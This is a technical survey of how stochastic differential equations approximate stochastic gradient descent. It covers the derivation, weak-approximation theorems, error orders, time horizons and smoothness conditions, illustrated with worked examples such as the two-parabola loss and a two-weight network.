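# Stochastic differential equations as models of stochastic gradient descent: what they explain and when they are valid

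## What is the equation, and how is it derived from SGD?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training neural networks and many other statistical models. It adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, using a small random sample of the training data to choose the direction of each step. This sampling makes the steps noisy, so two runs from the same starting point follow different paths. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes something that moves continuously in time under a steady push and a random one. Since 2015, researchers have used a particular SDE to approximate SGD, because mathematicians have many tools for analysing continuous random processes, while SGD's noisy steps are hard to analyse directly.

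### SGD and its noise

Training lowers a loss f(x). Here x is the vector of the model's parameters, and f is the average of n separate losses f₁, …, fₙ, one for each training example. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary gradient descent steps against it, at the cost of computing n gradients per step. SGD instead draws a minibatch of B examples at random, averages only their gradients, and takes the step

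x(k+1) = x(k) − η g(k),

where g(k) is the minibatch gradient at x(k) and the learning rate η is a small positive number.

The gradient noise is the difference g(k) − ∇f(x(k)). It averages to zero because every example is equally likely to enter the minibatch. The diagonal of its covariance matrix Σ(x) holds the variance of the noise in each parameter, and the other entries hold the covariances between parameters. For a minibatch of one example, this matrix is Σ₁(x), the average over i of (∇fᵢ − ∇f)(∇fᵢ − ∇f)ᵀ. Averaging B independent draws divides the covariance by B, so Σ(x) = Σ₁(x)/B. Drawing the B examples without replacement multiplies this by (n − B)/(n − 1), which is close to 1 when the minibatch is a small part of the data. Σ generally changes with the parameters, and it is zero wherever all the examples have the same gradient.

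*Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Li, Tai and E, 2015) uses a simple problem with one parameter x, batch size B = 1, and two training examples with losses (x + 1)² and (x − 1)². The average loss is x² + 1, which has gradient 2x and its minimum at 0. Each SGD step instead uses 2x + 2 or 2x − 2 with equal probability, so the gradient noise is +2 or −2 and its variance Σ is 4 for every x. At learning rate η = 0.005, each step moves x towards 0 by 0.01x and adds noise of +0.01 or −0.01.

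### Brownian motion and Itô equations

Brownian motion W(t), or the Wiener process, is the continuous-time version of a random walk. It starts at 0 and its path has no jumps. Its change over any interval of length s is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s, and is independent of everything that came before. The typical size of the change is therefore √s. For short intervals √s is much larger than s, so the path has no slope anywhere and ordinary calculus does not apply to it. In several dimensions, each coordinate is an independent Brownian motion.

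An Itô SDE has the form

dX = b(X)dt + σ(X)dW.

The vector b is the drift, the deterministic part of the equation. The matrix σ sets the size and shape of the diffusion, the random part. Since W has no derivative, the equation is shorthand for saying that X(t) equals X(0), plus all the drift up to time t, plus the sum of all the random increments up to time t, each multiplied by σ. In the Itô convention, σ takes its value at the start of each short interval, before the random increment is added. This suits SGD, where the noise at step k depends on x(k), not on x(k+1).

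To simulate an SDE, one can choose a step length h and repeat

X(t+h) ≈ X(t) + h b(X(t)) + √h σ(X(t)) Z,

with a fresh standard Gaussian vector Z each time. This is the Euler scheme, and its √h is the √s of Brownian motion.

### Matching one step

Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, run this backwards. They treat SGD as though it were already an Euler scheme and look for the SDE that it would be simulating. Start by splitting the update into the full gradient and the noise, written ε(k):

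x(k+1) = x(k) − η∇f(x(k)) − η ε(k).

Given x(k), the change in one step has mean −η∇f(x(k)) and covariance η²Σ(x(k)). An Euler step of length h has mean hb and covariance hσσᵀ. Now set h = η. The means agree if b = −∇f. The covariances agree if ησσᵀ = η²Σ, that is, if σσᵀ = ηΣ, and the symmetric square root σ = (ηΣ)^½ does the job. The result is

dX = −∇f(X)dt + (ηΣ(X))^½ dW, with t = kη after k steps.

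Two hundred steps at η = 0.005 thus take up one unit of continuous time.

The matching preserves only the mean and covariance of each SGD step. In the two-parabola example the equation is dX = −2X dt + 2√η dW. At η = 0.005, its Euler step pulls x by 0.01x, as SGD does, but adds a Gaussian kick with standard deviation 0.01, whereas SGD's kick is +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. These distributions are quite different for a single step, but the difference may not matter when η is small. Many kicks then add up before x has moved far, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent kicks is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of each one. Li and colleagues gave this argument in 2015.

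There is another argument for Gaussian noise, and people sometimes run the two together. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, apply the central limit theorem to the examples inside one minibatch. That needs a large B, and at B = 1 it has nothing to average. Adding up over steps needs a small η and works for any B. Their equation also looks different at first sight, because they count time in steps, so the learning rate multiplies the drift as well:

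dX = −η∇f(X)dt + (η/√B) Σ₁^½ dW.

Measure time in units of 1/η steps instead and one factor of √η drops out of the noise term, which leaves the equation above.

### Why √η, and why there is no single limit

One unit of continuous time takes 1/η steps. The drift contributes 1/η pushes, each proportional to η, so its total stays the same as η shrinks. The noise contributes 1/η independent kicks, each with covariance η²Σ. Because the kicks are independent, their covariances add up to ηΣ, so the typical displacement is proportional to √η. In the example, 200 kicks of ±0.01 produce a typical displacement of about 0.14. If η is 100 times smaller, 20,000 kicks of ±0.0001 produce one of about 0.014. Without the factor √η, the SDE's noise would stay equally strong however small the learning rate, unlike SGD's. As η goes to 0, the noise term disappears, leaving gradient flow, the deterministic equation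 dX/dt = −∇f(X).

The learning rate η appears in the SDE itself, so each η has its own SDE, and these SDEs approach gradient flow as η shrinks. SGD therefore does not converge to this SDE, and the common phrase "diffusion limit" is misleading. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write the equation correctly, with a noise strength of √(η/B), but call it a "diffusion-limit approximation". Ankirchner and Perko (2024), in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, speak of a family of SDEs, which is more accurate. They also prove that gradient flow, which has no noise, already approximates SGD with an error proportional to η. Adding the diffusion term changes the constant in that error but does not improve its order.

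Getting an actual limit with noise in it requires changing what converges. One way is to scale up the gap between the random process and gradient flow so that it does not vanish, as *Asymptotic Analysis via Stochastic Differential Equations of Gradient Descent Algorithms* (2017) does. The scaled gap converges to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is Brownian motion with a linear pull towards a centre. In this case, the pull varies in time.

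The other way is to hold one factor in the noise fixed as the learning rate shrinks. Lanconelli and Lauria (2022), in *A note on diffusion limits for stochastic gradient descent*, replace the factor √η in the noise by √η̄, where η̄ is a separate constant, and let η go to zero. They prove that the modified recursion converges in distribution to the SDE with η̄ in its diffusion term. This is good support for the Gaussian form of the equation, because that form emerges in the limit without the proof assuming Gaussian gradient noise. But the recursion coincides with SGD only when η = η̄. For smaller η it multiplies the gradient noise by √(η̄/η), which grows without bound as η shrinks. No choice of batch size would produce that in practice, since B would have to shrink in proportion to η and a minibatch must hold at least one example. The result therefore does not establish how close SGD at a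 given learning rate comes to its own SDE.

### What the continuous form buys

Itô's formula, the chain rule for SDEs, gives the average rate of change of any smooth function of X. For the loss f, this rate is −|∇f|² + (η/2) tr(Σ∇²f), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Fokker–Planck equation is a deterministic equation for how the probability density p of the parameters changes over time. In one dimension, it is ∂p/∂t = ∂(f′p)/∂x + (η/2) ∂²(Σp)/∂x². Exit-time theory gives the average time the process takes to leave a region. *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning* (Orr and Leen, 1992) already used the density of the parameters to predict how long noise takes to carry a learning algorithm from one basin of the loss to another.

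For the two parabolas, all of this can be solved in closed form. Starting from x₀, the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation is a Gaussian with mean x₀e^(−2t) and variance η(1 − e^(−4t)). SGD therefore behaves like plain gradient descent at first and then fluctuates around the minimum. Li and colleagues put the changeover at about (1/4η) log(x₀²/η) steps, which is about 265 steps for x₀ = 1 and η = 0.005. The SDE gives a long-run variance of η, while the exact value, calculated from the SGD recursion, is η/(1 − η). The difference is half a percent at η = 0.005, but at η = 0.5 the true variance is twice the predicted one. From η = 1 upwards, SGD never settles, although the SDE still gives a Gaussian with long-run variance η.

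In Itô's formula, ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the loss curves in different directions, and the largest of them is the sharpness. A flat minimum is one where the curvature is small, so the parameters can move some distance without raising the loss much. Many researchers suspect that models at flat minima do better on new data. This link is uncertain because, as Huang and Deng point out, one can rescale the weights of a network with ReLU units so that the curvature changes arbitrarily while the network computes exactly the same function. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

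Much of the interest in the SDE comes from the term (η/2) tr(Σ∇²f), which raises the average loss more where the curvature is large in the directions of the noise. This makes the term a natural place to look for implicit regularisation, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training algorithm and not from the loss or a penalty added to it.

### Where the equation came from

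Continuous-time models of noisy algorithms are much older than deep learning. Stochastic approximation theory goes back to Robbins and Monro in 1951, and later researchers, including Ljung and Kushner, proved that the iterates follow an ordinary differential equation as the step size shrinks. They used this result mainly to prove convergence. Kushner and others also found that an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process describes the fluctuations around the equation's solution. Control theorists knew of SDE models too, and Fradkov surveys them alongside deterministic ones in *Continuous-Time Averaged Models of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*.

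Physicists and neural-network researchers derived the equation from the probability density of the weights. Leen and Moody, in *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning*, the companion paper to Orr and Leen's, expanded the density's evolution in powers of the learning rate and kept the first two terms, which gives a Fokker–Planck equation. They credit Radons and colleagues with an independent derivation for neural networks in 1990. Their diffusion matrix is the raw second moment of the update, Σ + ∇f∇fᵀ, whereas others at the time used the covariance, Σ. Heskes, in *On Fokker-Planck approximations of on-line learning processes*, explained that the second moment is right if the learning steps arrive at random (Poisson) times, and the covariance is right if they arrive at regular intervals, as they do in SGD. Heskes also warned that the approximation has a mathematical basis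 only over fairly short times or close to a minimum, which excludes the escape times that people most wanted to calculate with it.

Two groups independently proposed the SDE in 2015: Li, Tai and E, and Mandt, Hoffman and Blei. Li and colleagues later described these as the first works to use SDEs to study the precise properties of stochastic gradient algorithms. That description is generous given what was in print by the early 1990s, but the 2015 work did turn the equation into a general tool. Li, Tai and E let the noise covariance vary with x, added momentum, and treated the choice of learning-rate schedule as a control problem. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei held the covariance constant, which is reasonable near a minimum, and used the resulting Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process to choose learning rates. They developed the idea further in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016),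 which gives the derivation under the heading "Continuous-Time Limit Revisited".

Both 2015 derivations were heuristic. Li and colleagues said that a rigorous treatment was outside their scope and checked the approximation numerically instead. On a quadratic problem in many dimensions, the SDE predicted a long-run variance of 1.813 at η = 0.005, and SGD produced 1.928; at η = 0.0001 both variances were 0.0250. In 2017 the same three researchers proved the approximation for losses that are averages over a finite data set, under strong smoothness conditions. Their 2018 paper relaxed some of those conditions and covered more general losses and SGD with momentum. Its results all apply to expected values over a fixed interval of continuous time.

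## In what sense, and for how long, does it approximate SGD?

### Averages over many runs

A solution of the SDE does not follow any particular run of SGD, because the Brownian motion that drives it is independent of the examples the run draws. In the two-parabola example with η = 0.005, SGD and the SDE both end up fluctuating around 0, typically at a distance of 0.07. At any moment they are about 0.1 apart, which is no closer than two independent runs of SGD would be.

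Li and colleagues therefore compare averages. Choose a test function g of the parameters, such as the loss or the square of one weight, and average it over all possible runs of SGD and all possible solutions of the SDE. The SDE is a weak approximation of order α if every suitable g has a constant C such that, for all small η,

max over k ≤ T/η of |E g(x(k)) − E g(X(kη))| ≤ Cη^α.

Here E is the expected value and T is the horizon, a fixed length of continuous time. C may depend on g and T but not on η. A suitable g has α + 1 continuous derivatives, and neither g nor those derivatives grow faster than a polynomial. All polynomials qualify, so the mean, the variance and every higher moment of the parameters must agree at this rate.

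A strong approximation instead bounds the distance between the paths, for example by (E|x(k) − X(kη)|²)^½ ≤ Cη^α. If the two sources of noise are independent, this distance shrinks only like √η, and only because both processes converge to gradient flow. Ankirchner and Perko point to a 2021 paper by Fontaine and colleagues that proves a strong approximation by coupling, that is, by constructing the Brownian motion jointly with SGD's noise. Li and colleagues keep the noise sources independent, so the weak sense is the useful one for them, with the advantage that SGD's individual steps need not be Gaussian.

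The smoothness condition excludes some useful quantities, such as accuracy on a finite test set. Accuracy stays constant as the parameters move, then jumps when a prediction flips, so it has no derivative there. Replacing the jump with a smooth ramp of width δ gives a second derivative of about 1/δ², and C grows with it. If the ramp is as narrow as SGD's fluctuations, which have a size of about √η, C becomes proportional to 1/η. This cancels the η in the order-1 bound, so the bound no longer shrinks with η. The definition also compares the two processes at one step at a time, so it does not cover exit times, the times at which a run first leaves some region, because these depend on the whole path.

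### The two theorems and their proof

Li and colleagues prove that the SDE is a weak approximation of SGD of order 1, provided that the loss is smooth enough and the gradients of the individual examples do not change too abruptly. A small change to the drift raises the order to 2:

dX = −∇(f + (η/4)|∇f|²)dt + (ηΣ)^½ dW.

The extra drift, −(η/4)∇|∇f|², corrects for the length of SGD's steps. SGD measures the slope once and uses it for a whole step, while a continuous process keeps updating it. On the loss f = ax²/2, one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − aη. Gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by e^(−aη), which is about 1 − aη + a²η²/2, so it lags slightly behind. The extra drift makes up the difference. (Whether it also helps to explain generalisation is a separate question.)

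The proof adapts a method that Milstein developed in the 1970s and 1980s for numerical solutions of SDEs. It starts with a single step from a point x. SGD's average move is exactly −η∇f. The SDE's average move over time η is

−η∇f + η²(½∇²f∇f + b₁) + terms of size η³,

where ηb₁ is whatever extra drift one chooses to include. With no extra drift, the averages differ by a term of size η². Setting b₁ = −½∇²f∇f, which is the same thing as −¼∇|∇f|², removes it. The average squares and products of the moves are η²(∇f∇fᵀ + Σ) for both processes, up to terms of size η³, and the third moments are themselves of size η³.

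A hybrid process takes l steps of SGD and then follows the SDE for the rest of the time, so it is the SDE when l = 0 and SGD when l = k. Raising l by one swaps a single SDE step for an SGD step and leaves everything before it unchanged. Let u(x) be the expected value of g at the end if the SDE runs from x for the remaining time. A Taylor expansion of u expresses the effect of a swap on the final average as derivatives of u multiplied by differences between the one-step moments. Each swap therefore changes the average by an amount of order η^(α+1). There are at most T/η swaps, so the total change is at most a constant times (T/η) × η^(α+1) = Tη^α.

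This argument needs an independent draw at every step. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, points out that practitioners instead shuffle the data, go through all of it, and shuffle again. The examples left for the end of an epoch (one pass through the data) then depend on those already used, and the existing theory does not cover this. Perko proposes a substitute equation driven by a Brownian path that repeats in every epoch with its increments rearranged, but does not yet have an approximation theorem for it.

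### Gradient flow has order 1 as well

The order-1 proof requires the average moves of SGD and the SDE to agree up to an error of size η², but the squared moves need only be of size η², so the covariance Σ doesn't have to match. Any smooth noise term of size √η gives order-1 accuracy, and so does having no noise, which is why gradient flow is also accurate to order 1. Li and Wang (2022), in *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent*, write that a first-order approximation "only captures the coarse gradient descent feature". Bréhier, Dambrine and En-Nebbazi (2024), in *Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Optimization Schemes Using Modified Equations*, call the step from gradient flow to the standard SDE "not relevant" for understanding the algorithm, since the order stays at 1.

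The order-2 theorem does support the SDE's noise term. SGD's parameters have a variance of size η. An order-1 bound allows an error of that same size, so even a model with no variance satisfies it. An order-2 bound allows an error of only η², which fixes the variance to within a relative error of about η. This also supports the noise term in the standard SDE, since the order-2 SDE's extra drift changes the variance only by something of size η². For the two parabolas, SGD's long-run variance is η/(1 − η). The standard SDE gives η, and the order-2 SDE gives η/(1 + η), which is about twice as far off. The theorem permits this because both errors are of size η².

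To find out which first-order model is more accurate, one has to compute the constants. Ankirchner and Perko did this for a general test function, and Perko extended the calculation to a wider family of equations. Suppose the model has drift −∇f and noise covariance ηD, so that D = Σ for the SDE and D = 0 for gradient flow. For small η, the expected value of g under SGD minus its expected value under the model is approximately

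η ∫₀ᵀ [½ tr(∇²v(Σ − D)) − ½ ∇v·∇²f∇f] dt.

The integral runs along the path of gradient flow, and v is the value g will have at time T if gradient flow continues from the current point. The first term comes from using the wrong noise. The second comes from leaving out the order-2 drift, as all these models do.

For the expected loss of the two parabolas, starting from x₀, the integral gives an error of −4ηTx₀²e^(−4T) for the SDE. Gradient flow's error is the same plus η(1 − e^(−4T)). With x₀ = 3 and T = ½, the errors are −2.4η for the SDE and −1.6η for gradient flow. Gradient flow is more accurate here because two of its faults partly cancel. It descends too slowly, which makes its loss too high, and it omits the fluctuations, which makes its loss too low. By T = 2 the descent is over, and the errors are −0.02η for the SDE and +0.98η for gradient flow.

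Ankirchner and Perko find the same kind of cancellation in linear regression, where SGD fits a straight line to a stream of fresh examples. They compare gradient flow, the full SDE, and a simplified SDE with its noise covariance frozen at its value at the minimum, as in Mandt and colleagues' work. Let the single input have mean 0, variance κ and kurtosis K (its average fourth power divided by κ²; a Gaussian has K = 3). Let s² be the variance of the error in the targets, and write B₀ = (K − 1)/2 and A = Tκ³e^(−2κT)(θ₀ − θ*)², where θ₀ is the starting parameter and θ* the best one. The leading errors in the expected loss, divided by η, are

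- full SDE: −A/2
- constant-noise SDE: (B₀/B − ½)A
- gradient flow: (B₀/B − ½)A + s²κ(1 − e^(−2κT))/(4B).

The full SDE is thus the most accurate only when the batch size B is below B₀. For Gaussian inputs B₀ = 1, so freezing the noise improves the approximation at every batch size of 2 or more, and removes its leading error at B = 2. Gradient flow is the most accurate of these models once B is large enough. With Gaussian inputs, κ = s = 1 and a start at distance 1 from the optimum, this threshold is 2.9 at T = ½ and 8.7 at T = 2. Starting at distance 0.1 with T = ½ raises it to 88, because SGD then spends nearly all its time fluctuating, which gradient flow does not capture.

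Ankirchner and Perko checked this ranking by simulation, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.5 and at least 100 million runs per estimate. The results matched the formulas, and the order-2 SDE beat all the first-order models in each of six settings. The ranking may not hold for other problems, because the error for non-quadratic losses has a further term whose sign is unknown in general. The formulas and the ranking also describe the limit of small η, and Ankirchner and Perko say that such results give no estimate of the error at a fixed learning rate.

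### How long is T?

The theorems fix T first and then let η shrink. For the two parabolas, T = 2 is enough, but training a typical neural network requires a much larger T. CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification data set, has 50,000 training images, so 300 epochs at B = 128 take about 117,000 steps. At η = 0.1, T is then about 11,700.

C depends on T, but the theorem includes no useful formula for this dependence. Li and colleagues note that C also depends on the test function, the number of parameters and the Lipschitz constants (which limit how fast the gradients can change), but they do not attempt tight estimates. Such bounds are usually proved with Grönwall's inequality, which, as Bréhier and colleagues note, can make them grow exponentially in T. The distance between two solutions of gradient flow that start close together can grow by a factor of up to e^(LT), where L is the Lipschitz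 constant of the gradient. Even with L = 1, this factor is about 10^5081 for the CIFAR-10 run, and multiplying it by η = 0.1 only reduces it to about 10^5080.

The approximation can be good even when the bound is useless. For the two parabolas, the SDE's leading error in the expected loss is largest at T = ¼ and then decays. But the error can grow exponentially where the loss curves downwards. Take f = −x²/2, the top of a hill, with x₀ = 1 and η = 0.01. After 1,000 steps, or T = 10, the average position of SGD is 1.01^1000, about 20,960, whereas the SDE gives e^10, about 22,030. The relative error is only 5%, but the absolute error is more than 1,000. Any error bound that covers every smooth loss must therefore allow for exponential growth.

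For losses of any shape, the exponential growth limits proofs to rather short times. Li and Wang show that the order-2 SDE remains accurate up to T = β log(1/η) for some constant β. Their proposition gives an error of Cη² at that time, but their argument lets the error of each swap grow like e^(αt) for some constant α. These errors add up to about η^(2−αβ), which is slightly worse but still small if β is small. The SDE takes roughly time T to leave a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions and upwards in others. Li and Wang consider the approximation too weak to prove that SGD leaves in the same time, because it stops being valid just then.

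### Three time scales

Descending the loss and settling at the bottom takes a fixed amount of continuous time T, or T/η steps. The theorems apply on this timescale, which is 500 steps at η = 0.01 and T = 5. Much of the interest in SGD's noise concerns what happens later.

The next scale is η^−2 steps, or 10,000 at η = 0.01. It matters when the minima form a valley of constant loss, because the gradient is zero along the valley floor and only noise can move the parameters there. The noise adds a covariance of ηΣ per unit of continuous time, and any steady drift it causes is also proportional to η. Travelling a distance of about 1 therefore takes a time of about 1/η, which is η^−2 steps. Because this time grows as η shrinks, a theorem for fixed T does not apply. At η = 0.1 this scale is only about 100 steps if the noise has a covariance of about 1, so the CIFAR-10 run goes far beyond it.

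Crossing a barrier from one basin of the loss to another takes about exp(c/η) steps, where c increases with the barrier's height and decreases with the strength of the noise. With c = ½ and η = 0.01, this is about 5 × 10^21 steps. Calculations of such crossings usually start from the SDE and assume that it remains valid for that long. Li and Wang say that an earlier analysis of SGD near local minima by Hu and colleagues took this for granted.

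### Theorems for all time

Some theorems give an error bound that does not depend on T, and they all rely on strong convexity. A loss is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction and at every point. On such a loss, solutions that start near each other come together exponentially fast, so an error made early in the run has little effect at the end. In the swapping argument, the derivatives of u decay like e^(−βt) in the remaining time t, for some β > 0. The sum of the errors becomes a geometric series, η^(α+1)(1 + e^(−βη) + e^(−2βη) + …), which is about η^α/β however many steps there are.

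Feng, Gao and colleagues (2019) obtained the first result of this kind in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation*. They assumed that the loss of every possible minibatch is strongly convex around the minimum, which is much stronger than assuming it of the average loss. They expanded the SDE's expected values in powers of η, kept the first two terms, and proved that their sum stays within Cη² of SGD's expected values at every step. They left open whether the SDE's own expected values stay this close, because its noise may grow without limit far from the minimum.

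Li and Wang closed this gap in 2022 by switching off the SDE's noise outside a large ball that SGD never leaves. The order-2 SDE is then accurate to Cη² for all time. Only the average loss has to be strongly convex, and only in the region that SGD visits. Individual minibatch losses can have any smooth shape there, as long as they slope inwards far from the centre.

Bréhier and colleagues study SGD with Gaussian noise. For a strongly convex loss f, they prove that gradient flow alone stays accurate to order 1 for all time, and that the order-2 SDE stays accurate to order 2 if f + (η/4)|∇f|² is also strongly convex, which the strong convexity of f does not guarantee. They also estimate how many steps SGD needs to reach a given accuracy. Using the order-2 SDE improves that estimate only if the noise decays fast enough during training, which does not normally happen at a constant learning rate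 and batch size unless the noise vanishes at the minimum.

Strong convexity rules out the situations in which the longer time scales matter. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, so SGD has no valley of minima to drift along and no second basin to reach. Networks with more parameters than training examples typically have valleys of minima, and their losses are not strongly convex even near these minima.

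When the loss has several separate minima, no theorem can guarantee in general that the SDE approximates SGD for all time. Feng and colleagues show that SGD with a small learning rate can stay in a ball around one minimum forever, because each minibatch gradient there is bounded and the pull towards the centre is strong enough to keep SGD inside. The SDE's Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the process has a positive probability of reaching any region. It therefore eventually visits the other basins and its averages change, while those of SGD do not.

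The SDE can give the wrong exit time even when the loss has a single minimum. In the two-parabola example, each step of SGD moves x part of the way towards either −1 or +1, the minima of the two individual losses. If x starts between them and η is at most ½, SGD never leaves that interval, so its exit time is infinite. The SDE leaves after an average time of roughly e^(1/(2η)), which is about e^100 at η = 0.005. This happens even though the loss is strongly convex and, for small η, the average of every smooth test function under the SDE stays close to its average under SGD at every step, forever.

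## Which conditions does the proof need, and do neural networks meet them?

The two parabolas satisfy every assumption of the theorems that Li and colleagues proved, but neural networks rarely satisfy them all. The assumptions concern the gradients, the square root of the noise covariance, the tails of the noise and how SGD draws its examples. A network in ordinary use can violate several at once, though some violations matter much less than others.

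### Lipschitz gradients

Li and colleagues require the gradient of each training example to be Lipschitz. For a random example γ, this means that

|∇f_γ(x) − ∇f_γ(y)| ≤ L_γ|x − y| for all x and y.

The constant L_γ may differ from example to example, but the average of its mth power must be finite for every m. A finite data set always meets this condition, but an endless stream of examples may not. In linear regression with a single input z, for instance, L_γ is z², so every moment of the input must be finite.

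The proof uses the Lipschitz bound in three ways. First, the bound guarantees that the SDE has exactly one solution. The solution is usually constructed by guessing a path, inserting it into the drift and diffusion to get another, and repeating, and the bound makes these paths converge. Second, the bound keeps SGD's moments finite. A Lipschitz gradient grows at most linearly in |x|, so one step multiplies a large |x| by at most about 1 + ηL, and T/η steps multiply it by at most about e^(LT). The swapping argument depends on this because the error of a swap made at x can grow like a power of |x|. Third, the bound limits how strongly the SDE's expected final value depends on its starting point, which the Taylor expansion of u requires.

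The theorems also require the average loss f to have some smoothness. For order 1, f must have a continuous gradient and derivatives up to the third that grow no faster than a polynomial, though the third may have jumps. Order 2 also requires a fourth derivative, and ∇|∇f|² must be Lipschitz. A Lipschitz gradient does not guarantee this last condition. For example, the loss x²/2 + cos x has a Lipschitz gradient, but the derivative of its ∇|∇f|² contains the term 2x sin x, which is unbounded.

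Even a network with two weights violates the Lipschitz condition. Suppose the network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and its only training example has input 1 and target 1. The loss is ½(uv − 1)² and its gradient is (uv − 1)(v, u). The second derivative with respect to u is v², which is unbounded, so no constant L works for all weights. If u = v, both components of the gradient are u³ − u, so the gradient grows cubically. From u = v = 5 with η = 0.1, gradient descent moves both weights to −7, then 26.6, then about −1,853, whereas gradient flow moves them smoothly to 1.

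With noise, the approximation theorem is false for this network. Suppose that every step adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the target, and start at u = v = 1 with η = 0.1. The mean of u² never exceeds 1.05 under the SDE, but after ten steps of SGD it exceeds 10^8000. The noise can push u beyond about √(2/η) in a single step, and each further step then roughly cubes it. For example, the first step takes u beyond 7 with a probability of about 10^−784, but the next nine steps then take u to roughly 10^6000 or further, which is large enough to outweigh the tiny probability in the mean. As η shrinks, such jumps become less likely, but more steps fit into the horizon T, and the mean of u² goes to infinity. Therefore, no constant C can satisfy the definition of weak approximation for the test function u².

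Nobody will ever observe such a run, and it would barely change the expected value of a bounded test function. The failure arises because the definition also requires the approximation to hold for unbounded test functions, and it is very weak evidence about typical training.

ReLU units violate the condition in another way. For one unit with weight w, input 1, target 1 and squared loss, the gradient is 0 when w is just below 0 and about −1 when w is just above it, so the gradient changes by about 1 over an arbitrarily short distance. Smooth activation functions avoid this jump. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) points out that networks with smooth activations such as Swish perform well, so assuming a differentiable loss is not very restrictive in practice. But smooth activations do not limit how fast the gradients grow, and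 the two-weight network's gradients grow too fast even without an activation function.

### Keeping the weights in a bounded region

Li and colleagues consider the Lipschitz condition probably the most restrictive in their theorems, and suggest two ways to relax it. One is to allow a different constant L in each bounded region, as long as the gradients grow at most linearly overall. The two-weight network fails even this weaker condition, because its gradient grows cubically.

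The other is to change the loss far from the origin, in a region that SGD never enters. Li and colleagues argue that typical losses decrease towards the origin there, so the iterates stay bounded. This isn't true of the two-weight network. At u = 0.005 and v = 100 the output is 0.5, and the quickest way to raise it is to increase both weights, which moves them further from the origin. It also isn't true of logistic regression on data that a hyperplane separates perfectly, where the weights grow without limit.

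The repair can still work, because SGD only has to stay in a bounded region up to time T. Suppose that the two-weight network's target is 0 or 2 with equal probability, that the weights start within √2 of the origin, and that T = 10. Each step adds at most 4η, plus a term of size η², to the squared distance from the origin. A direct estimate then shows that SGD stays within √43, or about 6.6, of the origin up to time T if η is below 4 × 10^−6. One can replace the loss outside that ball with one that meets the theorem's conditions, then apply the theorem to the altered loss. The estimate is crude, and SGD stays in the ball at much larger learning rates, but it gives an idea of how small η may have to be in a result proved "for all small η". The argument fails if the targets have Gaussian noise, because no ball then contains every run.

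Normalisation layers create the opposite problem near the origin. They rescale signals inside the network to a standard size, so multiplying the incoming weights by a constant c leaves the loss unchanged. Differentiating f(cx) = f(x) gives ∇f(cx) = ∇f(x)/c, which grows without bound as the weights shrink to zero. Li, Malladi and Arora acknowledge in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (2021) that deep-learning losses often violate the Lipschitz condition for this reason, but note that the condition holds if the trajectory stays away from both the origin and infinity.

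If rescaling all the weights x leaves every minibatch loss unchanged, the weights automatically stay away from the origin. The loss is constant along the line from the origin through x, so each minibatch gradient is perpendicular to x, and by Pythagoras's theorem an SGD step never decreases |x|. The SDE's solution never moves inwards either. Practitioners often add weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. This argument then no longer holds, and the proof needs a separate argument that the weights do not shrink too far.

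Some recent work replaces the Lipschitz condition with (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, which requires

‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁|∇f(x)| for all x.

(L₀, L₁)-smoothness lets the curvature grow with the gradient, which admits losses such as x⁴. *On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression, under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2025) describes this as a much more realistic assumption than a Lipschitz gradient. Perhaps it is, but the two-weight network violates it too. The network's minima form the curve uv = 1, where the gradient is zero and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is u² + v². At these points, the condition requires that eigenvalue to be at most L₀. But it is about 10,000 at u = 0.01 and v = 100, and further along the curve it exceeds any L₀.

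### The square root of the covariance

The SDE contains Σ^½, which may not be smooth even when Σ is. Consider two training examples with losses x² and 0. The average loss is x²/2, which has gradient x. The individual gradients are 2x and 0, so the noise is +x or −x. Its covariance Σ = x² is smooth, but Σ^½ = |x| has a kink at 0.

If Σ were equal to x for positive x, Σ^½ would be √x, which is infinitely steep at 0 and so not even Lipschitz. Without a Lipschitz diffusion coefficient, an SDE may have several solutions. For instance, an SDE with no drift and diffusion coefficient |x|^¼ has one solution that starts at 0 and stays there, and others that start at 0 and leave.

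This cannot happen if each example's gradient is Lipschitz. In one dimension, Σ^½ is the root-mean-square size of the noise. If moving x a short distance changes every example's noise by at most a fixed multiple of that distance, then it changes the root-mean-square size by at most the same amount. The same is true in several dimensions, up to a constant factor. The previous condition therefore implies that Σ^½ is Lipschitz, so the proof doesn't need to assume it separately.

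The smoothness condition is restrictive, because the proof differentiates Σ^½ two or three times. If Σ is positive definite, meaning that there is some noise in every direction, then Σ^½ is as smooth as Σ. *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (2017), which proves the approximation by a different method, assumes that Σ is positive definite. Li and colleagues consider this assumption often too strong in practice, and it is false for large networks. The deviations of n example gradients from their average add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. A network with 11 million parameters and 50,000 training images therefore has no gradient noise in more than 99% of directions. A singular Σ can still have a smooth square root as long as its rank stays the same. Kinks in Σ^½ tend to appear where the noise vanishes in some further direction, as it does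 at a minimum that fits every training example exactly, such as 0 in the example above.

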